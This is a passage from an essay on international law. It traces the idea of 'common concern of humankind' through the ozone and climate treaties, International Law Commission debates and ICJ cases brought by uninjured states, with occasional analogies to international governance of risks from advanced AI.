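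Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11, but the team found that these leaks could not easily explain the increase, which suggested that someone was making the gas again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, so the source was probably in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to arrive with other industrial pollutants, which suggested a source in eastern Asia.

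Two further investigations pointed to China. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues then analysed measurements from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations at these stations jump when polluted air passes over, and a model of the winds can trace that air to its source. The team reported in May 2019 that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The team could not locate the rest because too few stations were near other possible sources.

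The Protocol requires each party to "ensure" that its production stays within the limit, so output from illegal private plants counted against China even if its government knew nothing about them. Yet no government sued China or brought a formal complaint against it under the non-compliance procedure. China had not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction under the Vienna Convention, so a lawsuit would have needed its consent. The parties discussed the findings at their meeting in Quito in November 2018, asked their scientific panels for more analysis and called on governments to share what they knew. China inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and tightened its monitoring, but it reported finding far smaller quantities than the atmospheric measurements implied.

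Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. A parallel study of the Korean and Japanese measurements found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement ended most of the illegal production, though the study of eastern China found signs that production had begun to decline before the scandal became public. Either way, the informal process succeeded under favourable conditions. China had already banned the gas and had no obvious reason to defend the factories, and scientists in other countries could measure the breach without entering China. Training a dangerous AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air of other countries, so a similar right to complain would be less useful without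 inspections or other evidence.

### From common heritage to common concern

The climate label grew out of a more ambitious idea, the "common heritage of mankind". This is the legal status of areas or resources that no state may own, such as the deep seabed. Malta put the seabed on the UN's agenda in 1967, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea places its minerals under an international authority that must share the benefits. The 1979 agreement on the Moon uses the same concept.

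In 1988 David Attard, a Maltese law professor, advised his prime minister to do something similar for the climate. The government agreed on 22 August, according to the University of Malta. In September it asked the UN to declare climate part of the common heritage of mankind (UN General Assembly, *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda*, 1988). The foreign minister, Ċensu Tabone, presented the proposal on 24 October and, according to Climate Home News, called for recognition of a fundamental right of every human being to enjoy a climate that best sustains life.

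Tabone acknowledged that the concept of heritage was an awkward fit for the climate. It had previously dealt largely with property and sharing the proceeds of exploitation, whereas protecting the climate would bring no direct economic gain. He described climate change as a "common concern of mankind" and called this a corollary of the heritage doctrine. A state could still use the climate within its territory for its own development, but could not abuse it in ways that harmed everyone else.

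Malta's first draft resolution, dated two days later, referred to heritage in its title, but its first operative paragraph already called climate change a common concern (UN General Assembly, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind*, 1988). By 18 November Malta had revised the draft, giving it a new title without the word "heritage" and leaving the common-concern paragraph unchanged. The revision also softened "severe" consequences to "potentially severe", and "urgent action must be taken" to "necessary and timely action should be taken". The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 6 December.

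The drafts contain no explanation of why "heritage" disappeared from the title, but governments had good reasons to resist it. States can put a place or a mineral deposit under joint ownership, but not the climate. The gases that change the climate come from power stations, farms and forests inside national borders, and a claim that humanity owned the climate might have led to claims over those too. The United States had also refused to sign the 1982 convention, largely because of its rules on seabed mining. "Common concern" made the problem a shared one without changing ownership or territorial sovereignty. The same choice would arise for AI. Calling advanced AI a common heritage would invite arguments about who may own the models and share in the profits, which states could avoid by calling loss of control a common concern.

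The resolution was not binding. *Standing to challenge human endeavors that could change the climate*, an article published soon afterwards, classes it as "ultrasoft law" that had moved some way towards true law. It still had practical effects, because the General Assembly used it to endorse the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and to ask for proposals on what a climate convention might contain. Ministers repeated the phrase in a declaration at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989. A year later, UNEP convened a group of lawyers in Malta to work out what the phrase meant. Attard (1991) published the proceedings in *The Meeting of the Group of Legal Experts*.

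### What the preambles do

Common concern became treaty language in 1992. In the preamble to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parties acknowledged that climate change and its adverse effects were "a common concern of humankind". The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity, adopted the same year, applied the phrase to a task, the conservation of biodiversity, rather than to a danger. It also reaffirmed each state's sovereign rights over its own biological resources. Countries with tropical forests wanted this assurance because they did not want other states to use the shared concern to gain control over those resources.

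The other two treaties on Sánchez Castillo's list that predate the Paris Agreement use weaker versions of the phrase, which Cottier quotes in *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law*. The 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources calls them a common concern "of all countries", because every country depends heavily on crops that originated elsewhere. The 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage, which covers things such as traditional crafts and performances, mentions only a "common concern to safeguard" that heritage. Neither quotation refers to a concern of humankind.

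In the 2015 Paris Agreement, the parties repeated that climate change was a common concern of humankind and added that they "should" respect, promote and consider their human rights obligations when acting on it. Sánchez Castillo regards this as a new legal consequence of calling climate change a common concern. That seems too strong, because "should" in a treaty normally signals a recommendation, and the parties were referring to obligations they already had.

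Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's preamble is part of the context for interpreting the rest of the treaty. If an article is ambiguous, a court can prefer the meaning that better fits the purpose in the preamble. The ICJ used the climate preambles in roughly this way in 2025, when it held that states owe their duties under the climate treaties to all the other parties. But a preamble does not ordinarily impose duties of its own. The words "common concern" do not, for example, limit how much coal a country may burn. Cottier writes that the statement of common concern in the 1992 climate convention seems at first to be only a factual observation, since climate change affects everyone, but he thinks it also recognises a human responsibility.

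The label's clearest effect is to give other states a legitimate interest in domestic matters such as a country's power stations. The climate treaties build on this by requiring parties to report their emissions and policies for others to examine. The American lawyer Dinah Shelton, whom Sánchez Castillo cites, argues that issues of common concern no longer fall within a state's exclusive domestic jurisdiction. Scholars have developed wider theories from this idea, some of which would allow states to act unilaterally.

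Lawyers also associate the label with a duty to cooperate and with differentiated burdens. The 1992 climate convention calls for the widest possible cooperation by all countries because the problem is global, in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities" and capabilities. Industrialised countries accepted heavier duties under the convention, and only they took on binding emissions targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The connection makes sense because a problem shared by all countries requires all of them to contribute, and poorer countries will not join if they must do as much as those that caused most of the damage.

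Before the climate treaties, the ozone treaties already required their parties to report production figures, cooperate in research and give developing countries more time and money. The phrase "common concern" described and perhaps reinforced these arrangements, but states could create them without it.

### Why the results differ

By 2014 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had phased out more than 98% of ozone-depleting substances. A 2022 scientific assessment for UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Global greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990, according to the IPCC. Governments also did not fully meet any of the 20 biodiversity targets they had set for 2020.

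Emissions might have risen further without the climate treaties, so these totals do not prove that the treaties achieved nothing. Cottier thinks the recognition of common concern supported, and may have triggered, the first commitments to cooperate on climate change. He also credits it with leading to national biodiversity policies and an agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. But he concludes that states could not use it in any distinct way to solve the underlying problem that each country bears the cost of its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit. He thinks trade agreements work better because each side gives something and gets something back.

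The ozone layer poses the same problem, so the nature of the benefit cannot be the whole explanation. The Montreal Protocol gave states something in return for complying, which protecting the ozone layer did not do by itself. A country that joined and complied kept its access to trade, and a developing country also received money. The Paris Agreement has no trade restrictions against outsiders, and each party decides for itself how much to cut. Its compliance committee must be non-adversarial and non-punitive, and one party cannot bring another before it, although the Kyoto Protocol allowed this. A government worried about another's performance therefore has a clearer way to complain under the Montreal Protocol than under the Paris Agreement, even though only the Paris Agreement calls its subject a common concern of humankind.

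Treaty machinery is only part of the explanation, because CFCs were also a much easier target than fossil fuels. A small number of chemical companies made them, substitutes were feasible, and the US government calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to Americans than the phase-out would cost. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. If negotiators had copied the Montreal trade bans into the 1992 climate convention, many large economies would probably have stayed out. Advanced AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, but it is closer to fossil fuels in how much governments expect to gain from it.

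In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Most industrialised countries must cut production and consumption to 15% of their baseline by 2036, and most developing countries to 20% by 2045. Governments addressed this part of the climate problem through a treaty that did not contain the words "common concern" but already had binding schedules, trade controls and a fund.

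## The attempt to make common concern a general rule, 2011 to 2025

The climate and biodiversity treaties use the phrase "common concern" in their preambles but state no consequences for it. Two groups of lawyers tried to give the phrase legal effect. At the International Law Commission, the Japanese lawyer Shinya Murase proposed calling the whole atmosphere a common concern and recognizing a duty, owed to all states, to protect it. Thomas Cottier, a Swiss specialist in trade law, wanted a general principle that would oblige states to act on any sufficiently grave global problem. The Commission eventually used the phrase but denied that it created any duties, and Cottier's principle remains a proposal.

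### Murase's proposal

In *Protection of the Atmosphere* (2011), the paper that put the topic before the Commission, Murase called the atmosphere the planet's largest single natural resource. He argued that existing treaties dealt with it piecemeal and left some places, activities and substances unregulated. He proposed that the Commission draft articles that could become a framework convention, comparable to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

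The Commission took up the topic in 2013 on the condition that its work would not interfere with negotiations on climate change, ozone or long-range air pollution, or try to fill gaps in the treaties. It would produce guidelines, which were not to impose new rules on existing treaty regimes. Murase had proposed the project because of those gaps, so the conditions greatly limited what he could do.

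In May 2015 Murase presented three linked guidelines. One called the degradation of the atmosphere a common concern of humankind, another obliged every state to protect the atmosphere, and the last required states to cooperate. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3244th meeting* (2015), Murase said that the phrase "common concern" supported the other two guidelines but did not create substantive obligations. Some members had thought the phrase too weak and preferred "common heritage". He replied that the heritage regime for the Moon had never taken full effect and that states had declined to extend the idea to the climate or biodiversity.

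Murase said that the duty to protect the atmosphere was *erga omnes* in substance, but that no procedural law gave effect to it, so other states could neither sue over a breach nor invoke the wrongdoer's responsibility. In his view, they could do so only if the duty arose under a multilateral treaty. He probably meant this to reassure governments, but it is difficult to reconcile with the right of uninjured states to invoke responsibility under Article 48, which he cited in the same speech. Calling a duty *erga omnes* adds very little if no other state can rely on it.

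### Why the Commission removed the phrase

Sean Murphy, an American member, answered two days later. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3246th meeting* (2015), he pointed out that no treaty or international court had called the degradation of the atmosphere a common concern. The only support was the preamble to the 1992 climate convention, which was about climate change. States had since had many chances to repeat the phrase, but they left it out of the Kyoto Protocol and its amendments, the protocols on long-range air pollution, and the conventions on desertification, persistent organic pollutants and mercury. Murphy concluded that governments knew the concept and were avoiding it, because academics had read far more into it than the 1992 negotiators intended.

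He also complained that Murase kept changing his account of the phrase's legal effects. In 2014 Murase had said that it created substantive obligations and was closely linked to obligations *erga omnes*. By 2015 Murase found it hard to see how the phrase could create specific duties, and he rejected the reading that would give every state standing. Of the ten states that had commented on the phrase in autumn 2014, Murphy counted eight with serious concerns. Their most common objection was that nobody had defined it or could tell what obligations followed from it.

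Murphy also saw problems with a duty owed to all states. He asked whether countries outside the climate treaties would have to comply with them anyway, and whether any state could demand reparation from a polluter whose emissions had not affected it. He reported that Austria, China, France and Spain had already denied that such a duty existed. He also said that the ICJ had rejected Australia's argument for one in *Nuclear Tests*, but the Court never ruled on that argument, and Murase could not cite a judgment in his favour either.

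Other members were more sympathetic. Ki Gab Park of South Korea thought the phrase would trigger a collective response and strengthen the duty to cooperate. According to the International Law Commission's records, another member would have preferred a stronger legal regime but could accept Murase's proposal, partly because the concept created no specific substantive duties. Another wanted to establish the implications of the phrase before recognising it, and was only partly reassured by Murase's rejection of the more expansive academic theories. So some of Murase's support depended on his assurance that the phrase would have little legal effect by itself.

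During the same session, the Commission deleted the guideline on common concern and instead called protection of the atmosphere "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole" in the preamble. According to Sánchez Castillo, the official reason was that the legal consequences of common concern remained unclear, and the Commission preferred a statement of fact to a normative one. There were also doubts about the link with obligations *erga omnes*, and about whether the label should cover air pollution with a limited effect between two countries.

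### The wording of 2021

Seven months after the May debate, governments repeated the phrase in the Paris Agreement, which weakened Murphy's argument that they had abandoned it. The Commission then asked governments to comment on its draft guidelines. Their replies are in the International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2020). In six of them, ten states favoured the old phrase or asked the Commission to reconsider it: Antigua and Barbuda, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and, jointly, the five Nordic countries.

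The Dutch government found the fear of legal consequences unconvincing. It considered the concept generally accepted and thought new wording would only cause confusion. The Nordic governments suggested that the Commission could use its commentary to clarify any unclear implications of the concept. Portugal wanted the phrase because it was normative, which was why the Commission had avoided it. The United States thought the Commission should send the guidelines to a working group instead of adopting them, and Britain doubted that the Commission was the best forum.

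In *Sovereignty Strikes Back*, Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025), two of Cottier's former doctoral students, conclude that states' views on the phrase changed overwhelmingly after Paris. They list Japan and the Nordic countries among those that had accepted its removal, so some views did change. But only fourteen governments sent comments, one of them on behalf of the Nordic group, and none of the four states that Murphy had named was among them. The evidence shows that some governments, mostly European, no longer feared the phrase.

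The International Law Commission restored the phrase in its final text, *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021), whose preamble calls atmospheric pollution and degradation "a common concern of humankind". According to the commentary, the phrase identifies a problem that requires cooperation from the entire international community, but does not create rights and obligations "as such". In particular, it does not entail *erga omnes* obligations in the context of the guidelines.

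The Commission kept the duty to protect the atmosphere as a separate obligation to exercise due diligence in taking appropriate measures. It left open whether states owe this duty to all others, because its members disagreed. It considered the customary duty to prevent significant harm firmly established for cross-border air pollution, but "somewhat unsettled" for global problems such as climate change. The United Nations' *Guidelines on the protection of the atmosphere*, annexed to a General Assembly draft resolution in November 2021, still included the restored phrase.

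Murase had hoped the "common concern" label, the duty and cooperation would reinforce one another. The Commission kept all three but denied that the label implied a duty owed to all. A government that calls a new problem a common concern can therefore cite the 2021 commentary to show that it has not accepted any new duty by doing so. But the words "as such" leave states free to attach duties to the label in another text.

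### Cottier's three duties

Cottier was not bound by the Commission's conditions. His project began in 2015 and had produced a book and several doctoral theses by the end of 2021. The book's opening chapter, *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind* (2021), starts from his view that states gain no direct benefit from working on shared problems. To remedy this, he proposes that recognising a problem as a common concern should oblige states to deal with it.

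Ahmad and Bogdanova describe three such duties. The least controversial is a duty to cooperate. States now owe this duty only where a treaty or a particular customary rule creates it, so a government cannot demand help with every shared problem. Cottier would require states to consult openly and in good faith, set up the institutions the problem needs, and carry out their agreements in time. He wants to judge cooperation by its results, because states can now meet most duties to cooperate just by attending meetings.

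The next duty, which he calls "homework", would require each state to take adequate steps within its own jurisdiction, as far as its resources allow and with regard to fairness between rich and poor countries. These steps include implementing its treaties and adopting measures on its own initiative. Some of those measures, such as a charge on imports based on the carbon emitted in making them, may affect other countries.

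The most ambitious duty is to get other states to comply. Article 48 allows uninjured states to complain but does not require them to. Cottier considers such rights insufficient, because governments use them only when they have the power and it suits their interests. He would turn the right into a responsibility to act against states that free-ride or refuse to comply, including through economic sanctions. The measures would have to be necessary, proportionate and transparent. The acting state would have to give prior notice, and courts should be able to review the measures.

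Cottier gives the European Union's emissions trading scheme as an encouraging example. The EU extended it to all flights to and from its territory, so foreign airlines had to pay for their emissions. Other governments objected strongly, but Cottier thinks the measure led them to negotiate at the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Bogdanova's work on human rights shows how the duties would work together. A government that lacks the resources to protect its people should share accurate information and ask for help, and other states should respond in good faith. A government that deliberately commits grave and systematic violations would have to cooperate with states that want to investigate. If it neither cooperates nor ends the violations, other states could impose sanctions even though they are not injured. Existing law does not clearly allow uninjured states to do this.

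### Fields beyond the environment

For Cottier, a common concern starts with an actual or threatened transboundary problem that two or more states must act together to resolve or prevent. Many disputes over rivers and fisheries would meet that test, so he also requires that the problem be likely to harm global peace, stability and welfare. His group applied the doctrine to monetary stability, economic inequality, migration, sanctions for human rights violations, marine plastic and the spread of low-carbon technology. Cottier names food security, cyberspace, information technology and big data as fields still to explore.

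A problem can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is by being part of a concern that states have already recognised. Ahmad argues, for instance, that poor countries' lack of access to low-carbon technology is a common concern because it holds back action on climate change. Sánchez Castillo defended Murase's guideline with similar reasoning. Black carbon, a component of soot, both pollutes the air and warms the planet, so she argued that if climate change is a common concern, atmospheric degradation must be one too. This reasoning works well for soot, but as a general method it covers too much, since almost any industry contributes to climate change somehow.

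The alternative is to argue by analogy, as Bogdanova does. She compares grave human rights violations with the recognised common concerns by their gravity, their urgency and the need for states to work together. She concludes that such violations qualify because, on a mass scale, they can drive refugees across borders and threaten international peace. Murase had similarly argued that the Commission could reason from existing principles where states had not yet developed enough practice. Analogy can show that a problem deserves to be called a common concern, but under the Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, it cannot replace evidence that states accept the duties Cottier attaches to that status.

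### The reassessment of 2025

Ahmad and Bogdanova returned to the doctrine in a volume honouring Cottier. They acknowledge that world politics moved in the opposite direction to their proposals, towards subsidy races, disregard for international rules and governments that treat human rights as a purely domestic matter, but they consider the doctrine more relevant than ever.

Their evidence of progress comes almost entirely from environmental law. States repeated the phrase in the 2022 Kunming–Montreal framework on biodiversity. Countries that trade emission reductions under the Paris Agreement must report how each arrangement reflects the paragraph of the preamble that contains the phrase, though that paragraph also covers human rights. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the recognition of climate change as a common concern in a case that an association of older Swiss women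 brought against Switzerland. According to Ahmad and Bogdanova, this helped the Court strengthen associations' legal standing. The case did not concern one state's right to complain about another.

Elsewhere, there is little evidence that states have accepted the concept. They have not explicitly endorsed it for human rights. The International Union for Conservation of Nature tried to have it included in the 2023 treaty on biodiversity in the high seas. States had called the conservation of biodiversity a common concern in 1992, but the negotiators left the phrase out and chose common heritage, which already applied to the deep seabed.

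Ahmad and Bogdanova respond with a theory from international relations that governments normally contest new norms in the course of accepting them. Governments did contest many rules that later became law, but they also contest norms that fail, so resistance is not evidence that this one will succeed. Cottier himself writes only that a full principle "may eventually emerge" in customary law.

### Vagueness and pressure from strong states

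Murphy's complaint that nobody knows what the label "common concern" requires applies less to Cottier, who specifies what it should require. But his threshold for what counts as a common concern is still vague, because most serious international problems affect peace, stability or welfare somehow. His group found the doctrine useful in every field it studied, and the threshold would be a more convincing test if some candidate had failed it.

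A different worry is that strong states would use the duty to secure compliance to pressure weak ones. Argentina's comments on the atmosphere guidelines warned against disguised trade restrictions justified on environmental grounds. Ahmad and Bogdanova see the same danger of protectionism, but they reply that powerful states already use trade to get their way, and that world trade law gives them almost unrestricted freedom to impose sanctions in what they regard as an international emergency. Cottier's conditions would at least require these states to try cooperation first and keep their measures proportionate.

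This is a fair point about the current situation, but the safeguards work only if someone can enforce them. Courts often lack jurisdiction, and the state imposing a sanction would usually be the first judge of whether it was necessary. Ahmad and Bogdanova also concede that sanctions would hardly work against countries that refuse to share low-carbon technology, because the economies large enough to impose sanctions are the main sources of that technology. The same is likely to be true of advanced AI. In practice, the duty would weigh most on countries that depend on others for trade.

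Some governments also see any such principle as an intrusion on sovereignty. Cottier answers that sovereignty has always included responsibility for people's security and welfare, which a government can no longer protect without cooperating on global problems. He also says that his principle would not force any state to accept it. This preserves state consent but makes the principle much weaker, because the states most likely to free-ride could refuse to join.

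### What a new common concern would have to show

These debates suggest four requirements for a new candidate, of which the last is the hardest to meet:

- **A real problem that crosses borders.** Under Cottier's definition the threat of one is enough, so the harm need not have happened yet.
- **A need for collective action.** Cottier asks only that two or more states must act together. Given the doubts in 2015 about pollution between neighbours, a problem that can affect every country has a much better claim.
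- **Sufficient gravity.** Cottier looks for likely harm to global peace, stability and welfare. Sánchez Castillo finds that the concerns recognised in treaties involve either the conditions for life on Earth or something else essential to humanity.
- **Recognition by states.** Scholars can argue that a problem qualifies, but governments have to call it a common concern or say something equivalent. Murphy looked for the words in treaties and gave weight to whether states repeated them.

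Even a problem that met all four would only be labelled a common concern, and the label would not oblige states to act. Loss of control of AI is not part of any problem that states have already recognised as a common concern, so the case for calling it one has to rest on analogy and on what governments have said about the risk.

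## States suing without being injured, 1995 to 2026

While lawyers disagreed about what "common concern" should mean, governments began to win cases at the International Court of Justice over breaches that had not harmed them. The Court first upheld such a claim in 2012. In November 2026 it went further and ordered a state to make reparation at the request of another state that had suffered no injury. The successful claims all rested on treaties, and other rulings from the same period show that such a case can easily fail before the judges consider who may complain.

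### Belgium v. Senegal

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and fled to Senegal when rebels overthrew him. Courts in Dakar received a complaint against him in 2000 but held that they had no jurisdiction over torture committed abroad by a foreigner. A Belgian of Chadian origin had also filed a complaint in Belgium, which asked Senegal to extradite Habré in 2005. Senegal neither extradited nor tried him.

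Belgium relied on the UN Convention against Torture, which requires states to investigate a suspected torturer and then prosecute or extradite him. Article 30 gives the ICJ jurisdiction only after negotiations have failed, one side has asked for arbitration, and six months have passed without agreement on how to organise it. Belgium asked for arbitration in June 2006, received no answer and sued in February 2009.

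Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the torture. The International Court of Justice (2012) considered this irrelevant. All parties to the convention have a common interest in preventing torture and punishing those responsible, so each owes all the others the duties to investigate and prosecute, and any of them may demand that another stop a breach. The Court added that if it had required a special interest, often no state could have complained. It therefore did not need to decide whether Belgium had one.

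A duty to supervise AI developers might resemble the duty in this case, which requires the government of the country where the suspect is to find out what happened and act on it. Senegal could choose how to conduct its inquiry, but it had to begin as soon as it had reason to suspect Habré, which was in 2000 at the latest. Belgium did not have to show that the delay had harmed anyone outside Senegal.

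The International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had to submit Habré's case to its prosecutors "without further delay" if it did not extradite him (press release on the judgment, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite*, 2012). A month later, Senegal and the African Union agreed to set up a special court in Dakar. It convicted Habré in 2016 and sentenced him to life imprisonment, and he died in custody in 2021. The ruling was not the only cause, since the African Union had asked Senegal in 2006 to try him and a new Senegalese president was already willing to do so. But no other case of this kind has had such a clear practical result.

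### Australia's case against Japanese whaling

Japan used to hunt whales in the Antarctic under permits that the 1946 whaling convention allows for scientific research. Australia argued that the hunt was actually commercial and broke the convention's limits. The convention has no clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction, so Australia used the "optional clause" in the Court's Statute. This clause lets a state declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has made a similar declaration, as both Australia and Japan had.

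During the hearings a judge asked what injury Australia had suffered. Its lawyers answered that it was relying on the interest every party has in compliance with the convention. Japan did not contest Australia's standing, and the Court did not mention standing in its judgment of March 2014. By ruling on the claim, the judges implicitly accepted that Australia could bring it. The judgment is weaker authority on standing than *Belgium v. Senegal*, because neither side disputed it.

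The Court held by twelve votes to four that Japan had not issued the permits for purposes of scientific research, partly because the planned catch was not reasonable in relation to the research aims. It ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan called off the next season's Antarctic hunt, then started a new programme that killed 333 minke whales in its first season. In October 2015 it changed its declaration so that other states could no longer sue it over the living resources of the sea. In 2019 it left the whaling convention and stopped whaling in the Antarctic, as Australia had wanted, and it now hunts commercially in its own waters.

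### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and hundreds of thousands fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a small West African state with no direct connection to these events, sued Myanmar at the ICJ in November 2019 for breaching the Genocide Convention. Article IX gives the court jurisdiction over disputes between the parties about the convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment.

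Myanmar argued that only a state adversely affected by a breach could sue, and that The Gambia could not claim on behalf of people who were not its nationals. It called Bangladesh the most natural claimant. But Bangladesh had made a reservation to Article IX when it joined the convention, so it could not use that article to sue. Myanmar argued that an uninjured state could not sue in Bangladesh's place.

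The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected these arguments by fifteen votes to one. It found no legal basis under the Genocide Convention for Myanmar's distinction between the right to invoke another state's responsibility and the right to bring the claim to court. It also found that the victims' nationality did not matter, since governments often commit genocide against their own nationals, and that the large influx of refugees into Bangladesh did not affect other parties' right to act on the common interest. This nearly answers one of Asada's questions about Article 48, whether an uninjured state can still complain when the injured one has given up its claim. The answer is incomplete because a state that cannot sue has not necessarily waived its claim.

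The Court heard the merits in January 2026 and gave judgment on 19 November. By nine votes to six, it found that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for committing the crime. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), an Associated Press report, Myanmar must allow the Rohingya to return safely and voluntarily, investigate and punish those responsible, and pay compensation in an amount the Court will set later.

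In 2012 and 2022 the judges had referred only to establishing a breach and ending it, and had not said whether an uninjured state could also claim reparation for the victims. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) addresses this question in a separate part. Myanmar had argued that states had almost never made such claims. In *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig call the order the first in which the Court granted reparation to victims at the request of an uninjured state.

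The Gambia gets none of the money. Botticelli (2026), in *'Settled by the Court'*, quotes the Court as saying that a state suing without being injured "cannot seek reparation for itself". In earlier cases the judges let the two governments try to agree on compensation before returning to court. This time they reserved the decision for themselves. Botticelli says this was because The Gambia, though able to sue for the Rohingya, could not agree to a settlement on their behalf.

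For states that want to prevent a danger, the ruling on guarantees of non-repetition may be more useful than the ruling on compensation. The Court had usually presumed that a state found in breach would not repeat the wrong, but according to Hofbauer and Janig, the judges did not apply that presumption to Myanmar. They considered the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the wrong and the risk of repetition, and relied on the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denials. They still refused to order Myanmar to give all Rohingya citizenship, which they thought went too far.

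The judgment came seven years after The Gambia filed its case. It is binding, but the Court can enforce it only by reporting non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Interim orders are much faster. In January 2020, ten weeks after The Gambia filed, the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence.

### Claims against Syria and Israel

Other governments have since used the same treaties. In June 2023 Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria over torture in its prisons, relying on Article 30 of the Convention against Torture. The Netherlands had begun the required negotiations in September 2020. Syria did not attend the hearing on interim measures. In November 2023 the Court found that both applicants had standing at that stage because they were parties to the convention, and ordered Syria to do everything in its power to prevent torture and to preserve evidence. Bashar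 al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, before the Court had heard the merits, and the order probably had little to do with the end of his prisons.

South Africa sued Israel in December 2023 over its military campaign in Gaza, under Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Israel denies committing genocide. It did not contest South Africa's standing at the first hearing on interim measures, and the Court provisionally accepted that South Africa had standing. In January 2024, less than a month after the application, the Court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts and to allow humanitarian aid into Gaza. It added further measures in March and May. Israel read the May order, on its Rafah offensive, as a conditional restriction and continued the offensive. ABC News reports that a final judgment is still years away.

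### The dissents on standing

A few judges have disagreed with the reasoning in these cases. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur* (2012) found no obligation owed to all parties on which Belgium could base its claim. Senegal had appointed Sur to the bench for the case. Judge Leonid Skotnikov agreed that Belgium could sue, but would have based its standing on Belgium's own connection with the complaints against Habré. *Declaration of Judge Donoghue* accepted the majority's conclusion but questioned whether judges should interpret a treaty's substantive duties while deciding whether a claim is admissible.

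Xue Hanqin of China dissented on standing in 2012 and 2022. In the Habré case she pointed out that states can join the torture convention without accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, and that one state can complain about another to the convention's supervisory committee only if both have agreed to that procedure. She argued that the drafters would not have made these procedures optional if they had meant to let every party enforce the convention against every other.

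In the case against Myanmar, Xue (2022), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue*, called the proceedings "in essence, a collective lawsuit". The law firm Fietta notes that her disagreement concerned in particular the meaning of Article IX. She was also worried about the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which had asked The Gambia to lead the effort. If an applicant is really acting for an international organisation, she wrote, the respondent "may be placed in a disadvantageous position before the Court". According to *ICJ admits genocide case against Myanmar*, her reason was that several judges may come from the organisation's member states, as at least four did in this case.

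On the last point, the Court, including Xue, held unanimously that The Gambia was the applicant because it had sued in its own name over its own dispute with Myanmar, whatever had persuaded it to act. On standing, the majority held that Article IX covers disputes between parties, not only those involving injured states. Although Myanmar had appointed him, Kress agreed in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* that a party needs no separate legal interest to invoke the collective one. He also pointed out that the case did not raise the question of countermeasures by uninjured states.

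Xue's argument about optional procedures seems to confuse jurisdiction with standing. A state can owe a duty to every other party and still refuse to let a court rule on it. Her concern about consent is harder to dismiss. Myanmar joined the Genocide Convention in 1956, ten years before the Court held in *South West Africa* that international law did not recognise public-interest claims, and it could fairly say that it had not expected The Gambia to sue. The majority's best answer is that without public-interest claims, Article IX would be nearly useless against a government that destroys one of its own minorities. That argument is weaker for treaties whose breach usually injures another state.

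### Duties that exist only in custom

The ICJ has never upheld an uninjured state's standing to sue over a duty found only in customary law. It did not reach the question in *Nuclear Tests*. In 2009, Belgium claimed that custom obliged Senegal to prosecute Habré for crimes against humanity, and it later added war crimes and genocide. But Belgium had raised only duties under the torture convention in its diplomatic notes, so the Court found that no dispute about custom existed when Belgium filed its case and declined to rule on the customary claims.

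Precedent is lacking partly because of limits on jurisdiction. Article IX of the Genocide Convention covers only disputes about that convention. For a claim based only on customary law, both states would normally need optional clause declarations that cover the dispute, or a special agreement to go to court. The United States and China, for example, have no such declarations in force.

The reasoning in the treaty cases also does not apply directly to custom. The judges inferred each party's right to sue from the purpose the parties had accepted when they joined the treaty, but custom has no parties in that sense and usually no text from which to infer a purpose. Still, the Court's 1970 remark about obligations owed to the whole international community was partly about custom, and Article 48 does not distinguish between customary and treaty duties of this kind. If a customary duty is owed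 to all states and the Court has jurisdiction, the judges would probably accept an uninjured applicant, though they have not yet done so in a judgment.

Nicaragua's case against Germany may test this. In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany over its support for Israel. It relied partly on general international law and invoked the optional clause for jurisdiction. The Court refused interim measures the following month but declined to strike out the case.

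### Consent to jurisdiction

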